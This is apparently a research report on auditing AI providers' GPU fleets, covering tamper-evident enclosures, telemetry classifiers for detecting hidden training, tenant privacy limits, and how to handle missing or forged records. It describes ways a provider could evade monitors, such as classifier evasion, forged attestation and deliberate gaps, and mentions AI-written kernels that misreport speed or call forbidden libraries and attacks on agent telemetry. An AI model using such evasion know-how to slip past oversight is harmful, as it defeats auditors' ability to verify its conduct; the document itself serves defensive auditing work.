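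An enclosure can surround one chip, a server, a rack or a whole building. A large enclosure is quicker to design, but one breach exposes every GPU inside it, and someone may have to open it when a single part fails. Any enclosure also has to let out heat, up to 1,200 watts from a single Nvidia B200. Enclosing only the GPU would not stop TEE.fail, which targets the memory of the server's main processor, so a provider that still relies on TEEs would have to enclose that memory too.

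Some enclosures contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if anyone drills through it. Sensors can detect the change and trigger a circuit that erases the keys, but they need a battery in case the provider cuts the power. The device can instead derive its secret key from the mesh's properties, so damaging the mesh destroys the key. This needs no battery, but producing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

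Using hardware from several manufacturers protects against a flaw or backdoor in one manufacturer's product, provided the others don't share it. For example, three guarantee processors from different makers could run the same check and decide by majority vote. But buying both Intel and AMD servers would not have protected an auditor from TEE.fail, since both companies use deterministic encryption.

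### Tests that would settle the value of each protection

It is hard to say how much any of these measures adds, because hardly anyone has published tests that give the attacker the powers of a data-centre owner. Petrie and Aarne find it difficult to estimate what defeating a good enclosure would cost per device. An audit firm could learn a great deal by hiring a team to try to cheat on a small test fleet and giving the team genuine staff badges, administrator rights and control of the repair schedule.

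| Protection | Test | Result to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Measured configuration | Change every input the host controls, one at a time | How many changes alter the program's behaviour but not its hash |
| Seals | Open some servers during ordinary repairs, without telling the inspectors which | The share the inspectors find, and false alarms on untouched servers |
| Cameras | Repeat the seal test with and without cameras | How many more openings the inspectors find |
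| Enclosures and sensors | Have a specialist laboratory try to extract keys from several units | Time and cost per unit, and whether the keys were erased first |
| Diverse processors | Load a false result into one of three | Whether the vote rejects it, and how often honest processors disagree |
| Revocation | Declare a test key stolen | How long it takes every verifier to reject the key |

The seal test needs a fair number of servers. If the team opens 30 and the inspectors identify all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that the inspectors miss fewer than about one in ten opened servers. The team should also try to produce a forgery that is accepted under each combination of protections, since a seal that works well alone may add no protection when a good camera is already in place.

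The auditor could judge which claims the hardware can support from the effort the laboratory reports per unit. If defeating an enclosure took a month of specialist work per server, a determined provider might still do this for two servers to hide ten GPUs, but hiding the whole fleet would take more than ten years of that work.

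## How much should the auditor see? Counter access and tenant isolation

Even if seals and better hardware make a GPU's readings trustworthy, the auditor still has to decide how many to request. More detailed counters support stronger checks, but most of the work on the machines belongs to tenants, and detailed readings can expose their prompts, models and trade secrets.

Memory traffic data can help an auditor, but it can also reveal private information. *Measuring GPU Memory Traffic on the NVIDIA GB10 Without C2C Telemetry* (2026) used five detailed counters to measure a language model running on a small Nvidia chip for desktop computers. For each token, the model read all its weights from memory once, along with its stored intermediate results for the text so far. A model with 14 billion parameters needs 28 gigabytes for its weights at 16 bits each and 14 gigabytes at 8 bits. In principle,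 an auditor who knows the traffic per token could therefore detect that a provider is serving the 8-bit version, a substitution that Cai and colleagues could not detect from the answers. But the stored results grow with the conversation, so the same counters also reveal roughly how long a tenant's conversation is. They would also help a competitor estimate the size of a secret model.

### Nine readings a second

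Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how much an auditor can learn from basic counters alone. Once a second, they read nine values from each GPU:

- GPU utilization and memory utilization
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor cores and the memory
- the data rates to and from the host computer.

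Nvidia's GPUs have had these counters since the Pascal generation of 2016, and reading them does not measurably slow the GPU. The example fleet could put 60 sets of readings in each of its one-minute records. At four bytes a value, this would add about 3.1 gigabytes a day to the current 720 megabytes.

Rahman and Tajdari collected 445,310 sets of readings from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, about 117 GPU-hours in all. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 that they disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

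Their classifier divides the readings into 30-second windows and calculates 166 features for each, including the average power, how much it varies and whether it rises and falls at regular intervals. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies each window as training or not. The changes over time are essential. In a separate test on one type of GPU, 101 of 286 non-training set-ups had a ratio of computation to memory traffic within the range typical of training, so that ratio alone could not have distinguished them from training.

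Across the whole collection, the classifier correctly classified 98.21% of windows. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Accuracy was almost the same with windows of only five seconds.

These results have a physical explanation. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much computation as running the model forward, so training needs about three times as much computation per token as inference. A provider can train less or spread the extra energy use over time, but any training it does will still use that extra energy.

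Disguised training was harder to detect, especially when the evader had studied the classifier.

| Situation | Share of disguised training detected |
|---|---|
| Classifier had seen no disguised training | 0% to 100%, depending on the disguise |
| Classifier had seen other disguises but not this one | 59% to 100% |
| The same, with training spread over several GPUs | 99.6% to 100% |
| The same, but the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier | 43% to 87% |

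Before Rahman and Tajdari retrained their classifier, evaders who could study it escaped detection up to 94% of the time. The two researchers have released the classifier so that others can try to defeat it. This helps research, but an auditor should train a private version on examples the provider has not seen.

The results may not fully apply to a large service. The tests used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and none had many users sharing a model, which is the example fleet's main workload.

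### Three conditions

The detection rates assume that the readings are true. Rahman and Tajdari name three protections that a real monitoring system would need:

- a protected read path, so that someone who controls the machine's software cannot replace the counter values
- an authenticated channel, in which a key held in hardware signs the readings and nonces prevent replay
- verified monitoring software, so that nobody can substitute a classifier that labels everything as inference.

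Attestation can help with all three, but a provider that has extracted an attestation key can still forge the readings. If nobody can protect the read path, the auditor has to challenge the GPU directly, for example with the memory test in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), which barely slowed the model.

A power meter outside the machine offers a partial check on the read path. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug and compared its measurements with the power that the GPU reported. For ordinary workloads, the relationship was roughly

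power at the plug = 0.97 × power reported by the GPU + 76 watts,

with a typical error of 38 watts. If the GPU reports 200 watts, the plug should therefore show about 270. A measurement of 500 watts would mean that something in the computer was using 230 watts more than the GPU's report could explain. Some of the disguised training made the rest of the computer work much harder, and the plug recorded this while the GPU's counters did not.

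A power meter owned by an outside party provides a second, independent source of power readings, and it reveals less about tenants than the GPU's own counters do. However, an auditor would have to work out a new formula for each type of server, and a meter on an eight-GPU server cannot show which GPU used the power.

### Thirty-one false alarms every half minute

If all 1,000 GPUs in the example fleet were doing honest work, a false-alarm rate of 3.06% would make the classifier flag about 31 windows in each 30-second interval, or about 88,000 a day, assuming the windows do not overlap. Rahman and Tajdari started a new window every 15 seconds, which would double the number.

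Now suppose ten of the GPUs are training a model without disguising it. In each interval, the classifier would flag about ten windows from those GPUs and 30 from the other 990. Only about a quarter of the flags would be correct, so a single flag is too weak to support an accusation.

Repeated flags are stronger evidence than a single flag. Of the 120 windows in an hour, an honest GPU would have about four flagged on average and a GPU in training about 119. An auditor could investigate only GPUs with at least 60 flags in an hour. This would almost never single out an honest GPU if the errors were independent, but they probably are not, because an honest job that resembles training may do so for hours. In the worst case, all the false alarms would come from the same 31 GPUs, which would be flagged all day. Rahman and Tajdari report errors by window, so their results do not show how many honest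 GPUs would pass such a threshold. The auditor should measure this on known honest work, over several weeks, before relying on repeated flags.

An honest fleet's true false-alarm rate could be lower or higher than 3.06%. It could be lower because Rahman and Tajdari also report perfect accuracy on new, undisguised workloads from GPU models that the classifier had seen, so many of the false alarms may result from teaching it to recognise disguises. It could be higher because a service with thousands of users may produce patterns that the classifier has never seen. The auditor can lower the rate by requiring a higher score before the classifier flags a workload, but the classifier will miss more training workloads.

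The classifier works best as a trigger for other checks. If it flags GPU 417 70 times between 14:00 and 15:00, the auditor can look up how many tokens the request log assigns to that GPU for the hour, compare that count with a gateway's record, and recompute some of the answers. The auditor should still choose some of its checks at random.

Training may have taken place even if the classifier raises no flags, because it misses some disguised training and receives no readings from GPUs that are not on the auditor's list.

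### Twenty-four detailed counters

WAVE (2026), a system by Xu, Gong, Li and colleagues, relies on much more detailed readings. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it collects 24 counters for every kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU). A language model launches many kernels for every token, so these counters track the computation step by step.

WAVE can check whether a provider is serving a smaller model than it claims, because how much the GPU computes and how many bytes it loads depend on the model's dimensions. sept-usc's *Wave*, the software that accompanies the paper, searches for a model below the claimed minimum size that could have produced the counter readings. If it finds none, the readings support the claim. The software can also check a claimed maximum size. Its tests use minimum sizes 25% below and 25% above the model's true size, with models from the GPT-2, Llama and Qwen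 families on an H100 and two consumer GPUs.

The method works because the counters reveal the model's dimensions, which a developer may want to keep secret. The auditor could limit the exposure by running the search inside a TEE and receiving only the answer, but the raw readings would still have to be collected somewhere.

Rahman and Tajdari put WAVE's overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%, which means a task that normally takes one second would take 13 to 54 seconds. Their own method competes with WAVE, so an auditor should confirm this figure before relying on it. The auditor can do so with a test included in WAVE's software, which compares ordinary runs with runs that collect all the counters. If the figure is even roughly right, no provider could use WAVE on machines that are serving customers.

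Much of the slowdown probably comes from the tool that reads the counters. WAVE uses Nsight Compute, which Nvidia built for engineers examining individual kernels. *Measuring GPU Memory Traffic on the NVIDIA GB10 Without C2C Telemetry* read its five counters from a separate process while an unmodified server kept running. That study covered one small chip, but it suggests that auditors may eventually get some detailed counters without slowing the service much. Access rules would then have to protect tenants from detailed monitoring, because the slowdown would no longer discourage it.

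### What counters reveal about tenants

The nine counters give no access to weights, training data or the tenant's program, so Rahman and Tajdari call them privacy-preserving. But they did not measure how much someone could infer from the readings. Their classifier infers that a tenant is training a model, which the tenant might want to hide. If a tenant rents a whole server, a year of utilization readings would also show its working hours and perhaps the week it launched a product.

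*Shape and Substance* (Hadad, 2026) shows how much indirect measurements can reveal about the content of a request. It studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images, running on a user's own computer. Some of these models split an image into pieces, and the image's shape determines the number of pieces and therefore the processing time. Square images took about 2.3 times as long as elongated ones, and timing alone distinguished the shapes with 100% accuracy. Counters for the processor's cache, a small and fast memory, then helped distinguish dense images such as X-rays from sparse ones such as pages of text.

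Hadad used artificial images on ordinary processors that handled one image at a time, so the results do not show that an auditor could do the same with a busy GPU in a data centre. X-rays were also harder to distinguish from text on a processor with a larger cache. But processing times often differed by tens of seconds, and an observer could measure this from ordinary processor utilization, so limiting the observer to one counter reading per second would not have hidden the differences.

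Finer measurements can reveal the text itself. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues) shows that cache activity on a computer running a language model can expose the tokens the model processes and their positions. This takes far more than nine readings a second. If a model produces 50 tokens a second, one reading a second covers all 50, whereas a thousand readings a second would give 20 for each token. The sampling rate can therefore matter as much as the choice of counters.

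A detailed counter can also be revealing and easy to misread. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) examined a counter that measures how heavily the GPU's processing units are used. For the same step in processing a prompt, the counter read about 97% when the server processed the whole prompt and about 9% when the server had already stored its results for the beginning. An auditor might wrongly conclude that the GPU was almost idle in the second case. If tenants share stored results, someone who understands the counter might learn that another recent request began with the same text.

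Defenders use the same kind of leakage. *ShadowScope* (2025) uses indirect signals from a GPU to check that nobody has tampered with the kernels running on it. A signal detailed enough to expose a changed kernel may also let an observer tell one tenant's kernels from another's, so an auditor can't assume a counter is harmless just because it is used for security.

### One GPU, several tenants

A GPU's counters measure a whole batch of requests, not each request in it. Suppose GPU 417 draws 600 watts while it works on 32 requests, three of which come from one tenant. Dividing the power equally gives that tenant about 56 watts, but this is only an accounting convention. A request with a long conversation history needs more memory traffic than one with a short history, and the counters do not show which request caused the traffic.

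Many audits do not need to divide the readings among tenants. Checking the claim that a GPU does no training requires readings only for the whole GPU, and token counts from receipts or the request log are a better basis for a tenant's bill. When the auditor has to connect a suspicious hour with particular requests, the provider can replace the tenants' names with random labels. The auditor can then see that one tenant sent 40% of the tokens without learning who it was.

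A provider can also divide a GPU between tenants. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature creates up to seven partitions, each with its own share of the processing units and memory, but temperature and total power draw are still measured for the whole GPU. If one partition trains a small model while six answer requests, those readings combine the effects of all seven. Rahman and Tajdari tested whole GPUs, so an auditor would have to train and test a separate classifier for partitions, and power draw would probably be less informative.

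The partitions do not fully isolate tenants from each other either. *Behind Bars* (2026) found that activity in one MIG partition changes the timing of some memory operations in another. An observer could use this to infer when a neighbour launched kernels, and in language models these launch patterns are related to sensitive information. Restricting the auditor's counters therefore does not remove every leak between tenants. The auditor should not rent a partition next to a tenant for its own measurements, or let one tenant see readings that cover another, because either would add to the problem.

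A tenant with especially sensitive work can rent a whole GPU, which prevents others from sharing it and makes the GPU's readings easy to attribute. But every reading then describes that tenant alone, so the auditor needs stricter limits on who can see the readings.

### What confidential mode does to the counters

Confidential mode protects tenants partly by disabling measurement tools. Anthropic, in a paper on confidential inference, lists counters among the debugging features that TEEs disable inside the protected area. Anthropic is describing TEEs in general, but Nvidia's confidential mode has similar effects, including the disabled tracing that Asad and Grunseid reported. Nvidia says that in this mode FlashInfer, a library for running language models, replaces its usual timers with the GPU's own clock register.

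An auditor therefore cannot count on running a tool like WAVE on a confidential GPU. Turning on debug mode to restore the counters won't help, because the auditor has to reject machines in that mode. The nine basic counters may still be available, but the auditor should check each one on the exact GPU model and driver version. The auditor should also retrain the classifier on readings from confidential mode, since encrypted transfers between the CPU and the GPU may change the patterns.

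What the auditor can learn depends on who controls the virtual machine. If the provider runs the model, an attested collector inside the virtual machine can read whatever counters remain and sign them. If a tenant rents the whole confidential virtual machine, the tenant controls the driver, so a tenant suspected of secretly training a model would be supplying the readings meant to detect it. The provider's software outside the virtual machine would see very little. The auditor could ask every such tenant to run an attested collector, but some would refuse to let an outsider's program into their protected environment. A power meter outside the server avoids that dispute but provides much weaker evidence.

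### Limits on the auditor's access

The usual remedy in computer security is least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access it needs for its task. An auditor's task is to test a stated claim, so the claim should determine which counters the auditor can read. An auditor testing whether GPUs are being used to train models does not need prompts or a list of kernels.

| Limit | Possible rule for the example fleet | Risk it reduces |
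|---|---|---|
| Read-only collector | It can read counters but cannot change settings, start programs or open tenants' memory | A stolen auditor's password gives control of the machines |
| Fixed list and rate | Nine basic counters, once a second | The audit gradually turns into detailed surveillance |
| Separate keys | One key signs readings, another signs receipts, and each auditor has its own decryption key | One stolen key exposes or falsifies everything |
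| Aggregation | The auditor normally receives one score per window | Raw readings reveal a tenant's habits |
| Retention | Delete raw readings after 30 days unless they belong to an open investigation | A later leak exposes years of activity |
| Log of reads | Record who read which GPU's data, when and why | An auditor looks at data it does not need |

The collector itself should enforce the list of counters and the sampling rate. If it is an attested program, adding a tenth counter or reading the counters 100 times a second requires a new version with a different hash. Tenants or their representative can then review the change before it takes effect.

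Hourly averages would hide the patterns that the classifier depends on, so the collector should run the classifier on the one-second readings and aggregate the results afterwards. Averaging also doesn't protect a tenant who was the only user of a group of GPUs, because the group's average is that tenant's data. The provider could require at least five tenants behind any figure it releases, with an exception for GPUs under investigation.

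A provider could study a classifier that runs on its own machine and learn how to evade it. To prevent this, the auditor can encrypt the classifier and release the key only to a TEE whose attestation it has checked. The scores should also leave the TEE encrypted, since a provider that can see which windows raise a flag can adjust its workload until none do. If the auditor does not trust the TEE to resist the machine's owner, it has to receive the raw readings and run the classifier itself, which gives tenants less privacy.

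Chip designers face a similar problem when they want performance data from their customers' GPUs. *Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs* (2025) argues that existing tools do not give users a private way to share such data with manufacturers. An auditor's task is harder, because a chip designer can improve a product using averages over thousands of users, while an auditor looking for ten hidden GPUs eventually has to examine individual machines.

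The auditor can request data in stages, starting with scores for every GPU and asking for raw readings only from those with repeated flags. If it then needs detailed counters, the provider can move the tenants' work off one GPU and let the auditor send its own prompts to the same model. This test involves no tenant data, and a slow tool doesn't delay customers. With the overhead that Rahman and Tajdari attribute to WAVE, a ten-second test would take about two to nine minutes. The test is a reasonable way to check the size of the served model, provided an attestation or a hash shows that the provider has not loaded a different model for it. It cannot detect a training job that the provider pauses until the auditor has finished.

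Deleting old readings must not look like tampering. Before the audit begins, the provider and the auditor should sign a schedule of which records will be deleted and when. The provider keeps the Merkle roots after deletion, so it can still prove that any saved readings belonged to the original log. For an annual audit, the auditor should also save a random sample from each month, because a 30-day limit would otherwise leave it with evidence from only the last month.

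If the auditor alone writes the log of its reads, that log has the same weakness as the provider's own log. The collector should therefore write an entry before it releases any readings and send regular checkpoints to a representative of the tenants. The representative needs to see which GPUs the auditor examined and the stated reason, but not the readings.

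## What should happen when evidence is missing or invalid?

Some records are missing because they were deleted on an agreed schedule, but a fleet of 1,000 GPUs also loses records when a machine crashes, a cable fails or a certificate expires. The auditor and the provider should agree in advance whether the auditor withholds a favourable verdict when such gaps occur and, separately, whether the service stops answering customers.

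When evidence is missing or invalid, an audit can fail closed on the verdict, meaning that it withholds a pass, and still let the service run. This is because delaying a verdict does much less harm than stopping the service. An auditor can wait a week for a missing record before reaching a verdict, but a hospital that uses the model to summarise patients' notes would notice within seconds if the service stopped.

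### Three verdicts

The auditor can use Zhao's three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. Suppose a provider claims that its GPUs did no training in March. The claim is contradicted if an authenticated record shows training, and supported if the records demonstrably cover all the GPUs' work that month and show no training. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

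An undecidable verdict is useful if it identifies the missing or invalid record. From "GPU 417 sent nothing between 14:00 and 15:00", the provider knows what to look for and everyone else knows how much is in doubt.

In one of Zhao's teaching examples, a firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its AI agent sent to outsiders in March. The auditor finds no approval for two of the emails. For the first, the approval server's log is complete for the relevant period, so the missing approval contradicts the claim. For the second, the firm lost the relevant hour of the log while moving it to new storage, so the verdict is undecidable. An auditor who did not check whether the log was complete could wrongly conclude that the second email also contradicts the claim.

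| What the auditor finds | Verdict on "these GPUs did no training in March" |
|---|---|
| A genuine record of a training job on GPU 417, and nothing at all from ten other GPUs | Contradicted |
| No records from GPU 417 for one hour | Undecidable |
| A record from GPU 417 with an invalid signature | Undecidable, unless the provider can supply a valid record |
| Two validly signed records for the same GPU and minute, with different readings | Undecidable, but something is wrong with the signer or its key |
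| Trustworthy records of all the work on every GPU in an independent inventory, with no training among it | Supported |

### When the check itself fails

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelAudit*, applied similar rules to 716 records of GPU kernels, most of them written by AI models. Their audit asked whether each kernel gave correct results, did its own work instead of calling a forbidden library, and reported its speed honestly. A check could pass, fail, be inconclusive because its preconditions weren't met, or be unsupported because the tool could not perform it. The audit combined the three results as follows:

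- If any check failed, the kernel failed.
- If none failed but at least one was inconclusive or unsupported, the result was inconclusive.
- The kernel could pass only if all three checks passed.

A tool failure alone could never cause a kernel to fail the audit. Of the records, 172 passed, 397 failed and 147 were inconclusive. Human reviewers who did not know the audit's results examined 19 of the inconclusive records and found defects in eight. Counting inconclusive results as passes would therefore have certified many defective kernels, and counting them as failures would probably have rejected some sound ones.

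The audit also counted a violation when other evidence was missing. In one collection, 46 kernels failed to build. For 17 of them, the program ran ordinary library code instead, and the audit failed them because that code did work the task had reserved for the kernel. Even if the library code had followed the task's rules, the kernel could not have passed, because it never ran.

These rules leave many cases undecided. When Li and colleagues used their audit to choose kernels for 232 tasks, it approved one for only 62 (26.7%). Of those 62 kernels, one was unsafe and one had not been reviewed, so between 1.6% and 3.2% were unsafe. Six existing validators each approved kernels for between 40.1% and 90.5% of the tasks, but 15.1% to 40.5% of the kernels they approved were unsafe. A provider audit with equally strict rules could easily leave most of its claims undecided in the first year.

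Li and colleagues ran the checks on their own equipment. In a provider audit, the provider runs much of the equipment and can make a tool fail on purpose. A tool failure alone still should not count as proof of wrongdoing, but repeated failures must have consequences for the provider, because otherwise a provider whose records would contradict its claim will prefer to lose them.

The auditor should also confirm that its instruments were working before it interprets their output. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) accepted a test run only if all its data sources passed a health check, and they classed a failed analysis as insufficient data, not as a negative result (*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*). *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a checklist for failed runs on AI servers. The first checks are whether the run produced any measurements and a real answer, and later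 ones cover the GPU, the storage and the software versions. It warns that a non-empty log is not enough to show that a run was valid.

An auditor's verifier should check the content of every record, even if it arrives on time and is marked as successful. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in AI serving systems, finds that the most dangerous failures are mostly silent, meaning that the server returns the standard code for success but the content is corrupt.

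### Should the service stop?

The best reason to stop a service is that some harm can't be undone, even if a later audit finds the error. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) gives the example of a medical assistant that drafts a reassuring reply to a patient who feels dizzy after starting a new medicine. If the safety check is too uncertain, the system withholds the draft and refers the case for review.

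Stopping also keeps the provider from earning money while evidence is missing, which gives it a reason to repair a broken collector quickly. The gateway that Bednar inspected lacked this safeguard, since it recorded its check of the next machine but carried on if the check failed.

A strict check on every request can turn one fault into a general outage. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway that uses an AI model to check every action an agent attempts through its tools. If the checking model is unavailable, the gateway refuses all such actions, for every agent, until the model recovers.

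A crash in the service that checks Google customers' quotas caused an outage on June 12, 2025. According to Google's incident report, quoted by Willison (2025), the service crashed after a policy change with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds. Google will redesign the service to fail open, so that requests still go through when a check fails, according to the part of the report that Ventrata reproduces. The crash also took down the system Google uses to announce outages, which delayed its first public report by about an hour. Quotas matter less than audit evidence, but a verifier that had to approve every request could fail in the same way. Its failure could also disable the auditor's alarm if both ran on the provider's network.

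Attackers can exploit an audit system whether it drops records under load or tries to keep them all. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studied attackers who flood a computer's audit system with events. Such an attacker needs no administrator rights and may only have to send many requests to a complicated web application on the same machine. Systems that protected performance dropped up to 90% of their records, which would hide a second attack. Systems that tried to keep every record slowed other applications by up to 59.1% on average.

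Jiang and colleagues avoided this choice by making each program process its own audit records with its own share of the machine's resources, so a program that floods the log mainly slows itself. Their system kept every record during the flood and slowed three popular applications by only 4.0% on average. A provider should similarly limit each tenant's effect on the log. Even so, if a service shuts down after ten minutes without evidence, an extortionist could force a shutdown by cutting the right cable.

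Shutting down can also be the wrong remedy for the suspected violation. If the provider is secretly training a model, blocking customers' requests doesn't stop the training and frees more GPUs for it. Disconnecting the server that isn't reporting from the others would be more useful. If it is unclear which model is answering, the provider can return to the last version with complete and valid records. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) recommends this for robots. After any failure, the system restores the software to the version in the audit record and logs the restoration.

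The US government's standard catalogue of security controls gives organisations some choice in how they respond when audit logging fails. The basic control, reproduced in csf.tools' *AU-5*, requires an organisation to alert named people within a set time and then take any further action it has defined. A stricter version, in myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure*, calls for a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced service, unless the organisation has another way to log. According to its guidance, a logging failure may not be serious enough to justify a complete shutdown.

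The case for always withholding a "supported" verdict is much stronger than the case for always stopping the service. A provider should stop only the part of the service where the missing evidence directly concerns serious, hard-to-reverse harm.

### What failing closed achieved in one experiment

Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, measured both policies under attack. Their system checks AI agents' telemetry and intervenes when an agent breaks a rule. Only the riskiest 18% of operations, those involving personal data of EU citizens, ran in fail-closed mode.

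| Attack | Mode | Detected | Bypassed the controls | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Fail-closed | 98.7% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Forgery | Fail-open | 98.7% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Replay | Fail-closed | 99.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Omission | Fail-closed | 92.3% | 7.7% | 11.5% |
| Omission | Fail-open | 92.3% | 7.7% | 0.0% |

Failing closed reduced the bypass rate for forgery from 18.4% to 1.3%, but it also reduced availability by 8.2%. The system detected the same share of forgeries in both modes, but in fail-open mode it let some suspicious operations continue.

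When records were omitted, failing closed reduced availability even more and did not lower the bypass rate at all. The system can refuse an operation if a forged record has the wrong signature, but to respond to a missing record, it first has to notice that the record should exist. Pathak and Jain trained a statistical model on about 8,000 normal sequences of events, such as an order agent starting, validating an order, routing it and confirming it. The model raises an alert when it receives an unlikely sequence of events. Simply counting events had detected only 71% of omissions, because honest agents also work in bursts.

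The model missed 7.7% of the omissions, mainly when agents retried a task or switched to a fallback in ways that were not in the training data. The bypass rate was also 7.7% in both modes, because neither mode can respond to an undetected omission. But Pathak and Jain apparently count an omission as a bypass only if the detector missed it. In fail-open mode, some operations with detected omissions may still have gone ahead, and a count that included them might have shown some benefit from failing closed. The result therefore supports improving detection more than it supports always failing open.

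The test system consisted of five AI agents that handled orders for an online shop, and the attackers did not adapt to its defences. A GPU fleet's telemetry is much more regular, so counting finds every missing record from a GPU on the inventory. The request log is more like the agents' telemetry, because its length is unpredictable.

### Answering before or after storing the record

The provider can prevent some gaps by safely storing the record of a request before sending the answer. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) explains why a provider must choose which to do first. If it sends the answer first and the power fails before the record is stored, the customer has an answer that is missing from the log. A faster queue shortens the time in which this can happen, and a signature protects the record once it exists, but neither removes the risk.

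Beshane measured the overhead with a program that checks requests against a policy and signs a receipt for each decision. In buffered mode, the program hands the record to the operating system and continues, although the record may still be only in memory. In synchronised mode, it waits until the computer reports that the record is in permanent storage.

| Mode | Typical time per request | Requests per second |
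|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, no record | 0.001 milliseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Signed record, buffered | 0.14 milliseconds | 27,193 |
| Signed record, synchronised | 16.0 milliseconds | About 242 |

The tests ran on one Apple computer with four parallel workers. Adding workers did not help in synchronised mode, because the program writes records one at a time to keep them in order. With eight workers, the typical wait doubled to 32 milliseconds.

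For a language model that takes several seconds to answer, an extra 16 milliseconds is hardly noticeable. The limit of 242 requests a second is a bigger problem. It is ample for the example fleet's 17 telemetry records a second, but a service with a billion requests a day averages about 11,600 a second and would need about 48 such logs. The provider could reduce that number by storing many records in one operation, though some records would wait slightly longer.

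Many services send an answer word by word, so its hash isn't known until the end. The provider could store one record with the request's hash before it sends the first word and another with the answer's hash before it sends the last. A crash between the two would leave a visible incomplete entry instead of no entry.

Beshane's receipts show whether the record had reached permanent storage, so a provider that chooses speed over durability can disclose it. If writing a record fails, the program stops instead of skipping a number. After a restart, it removes an incomplete last entry but will not open a log with a gap. These safeguards protect against crashes and ordinary faults, but not against an owner who replaces the program, the keys and the log together.

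### 144 gaps a day

Suppose the example fleet accidentally loses one telemetry record in 10,000. That is 144 of its 1,440,000 daily records, or about one a week from each GPU. An auditor who rejected any day with a gap would reject practically every day, because if the losses are independent, the chance of a day without one is 0.9999^1,440,000, or less than 1 in 10^62. If the service stopped at every gap and one gap in 145 was deliberate, it would stop needlessly 144 times for each useful stop.

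Tolerating the gaps leaves 144 GPU-minutes (2.4 GPU-hours) a day unobserved. How much this matters depends on the claim. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so a year of such gaps allows at most about 3 × 10^21 operations. At that rate, a provider would need more than 30,000 years to reach the Illinois act's threshold of 10^26 operations. But 2.4 GPU-hours may be enough to train a small adapter, so an auditor who tolerates the gaps can't decide whether a claim of no training at all is true.

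The auditor can avoid this by putting a tolerance into the claim, for example "these GPUs did at most three GPU-hours of training a day", and counting every unobserved minute as training. A day with 144 gaps can support this claim if the other records show no training, but it could never support a claim that no training took place. Zhao's method requires the auditor to fix the claim before reading any records, so the provider cannot ask for a larger tolerance after a day with too many gaps.

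A dishonest provider can also exploit a tolerance for missing evidence by hiding work up to the limit. If accidental losses are independent and average 144 GPU-minutes a day, a limit of 180 would wrongly flag an honest provider about one day in 600. But a provider that quietly repaired its network so that it lost nothing by accident could hide 180 GPU-minutes every day. The pattern of gaps also matters, because 180 consecutive missing minutes on one GPU are far more useful for training than single minutes scattered across the fleet.

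### A graded rule

American power stations measure their own emissions, and for many years they have followed a graded rule for filling the gaps when their monitors fail. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* sets out which values the operator must use. For sulphur dioxide, the value depends on how often the monitor has been working and how long the gap is.

| Monitor availability | Short gap | Long gap |
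|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | At least the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | At least the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
| 80% to 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Below 80% | Highest value the unit could produce | The same |

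When a power station's emissions monitor fails, substitute values replace the missing readings. A brief failure has little effect on an operator with a good record. The substitute values become less favourable as the monitor becomes less reliable, so an operator rarely gains by switching it off during a week of high emissions. The power station keeps running throughout. The same approach suits a GPU fleet, with an attempt to recover the missing record before any values are substituted.

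The collector should first resend a missing record, so it has to keep each record until the auditor confirms receipt. After each failed attempt, it should wait longer, with some randomness in the delay, because *FailureAtlas* documents retry storms, in which simple recovery systems make a failure worse by repeating requests. The receiver should treat an exact copy as the same record and reject a changed one, as Beshane's program does with repeated requests. Suppose that resending recovers 130 of the 144 records lost each day, and that the other 14 can't be recovered because machines crashed before creating them. If the crashes are independent, a limit of 25 gaps a day would wrongly flag about one day in 400.

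The deadline for resending a missing record should depend on whether a later record in the hash chain has already fixed its contents. If the auditor has the record for 14:04 but not the one for 14:03, it can safely accept the missing record a day later. If GPU 417 has sent nothing since 14:02, no later hash fixes the missing readings, and the provider could use the time to invent suitable ones. Ten minutes is a more sensible limit in that case.

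The auditor should then investigate a random sample of the remaining gaps, using the GPU's energy total, an outside power meter or a gateway's record of requests. Suppose it investigates one gap in five, and an investigation exposes a deliberate gap half the time. Each deliberate gap then has a 10% chance of being exposed. A provider that creates ten a day has a 35% chance of going undetected for one day, but less than a 0.1% chance of going undetected for a week. These figures assume that the investigations are independent, so the auditor should vary its methods.

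Pathak and Jain's results support using several levels of response. Their system could allow an operation, send an alert, flag it, redirect it or quarantine the agent, and repeated violations moved an agent up the scale. When they reduced the choice to allowing or denying, the share of legitimate operations that the system wrongly acted on rose from 1.1% to 8.9%. For the example fleet, the scale might look like this:

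| Situation | Auditor's response | Effect on the service |
|---|---|---|
| A record is one minute late | Ask the collector to resend it | None |
| GPU silent for ten minutes | Send a challenge, and count the gap as possible training | None |
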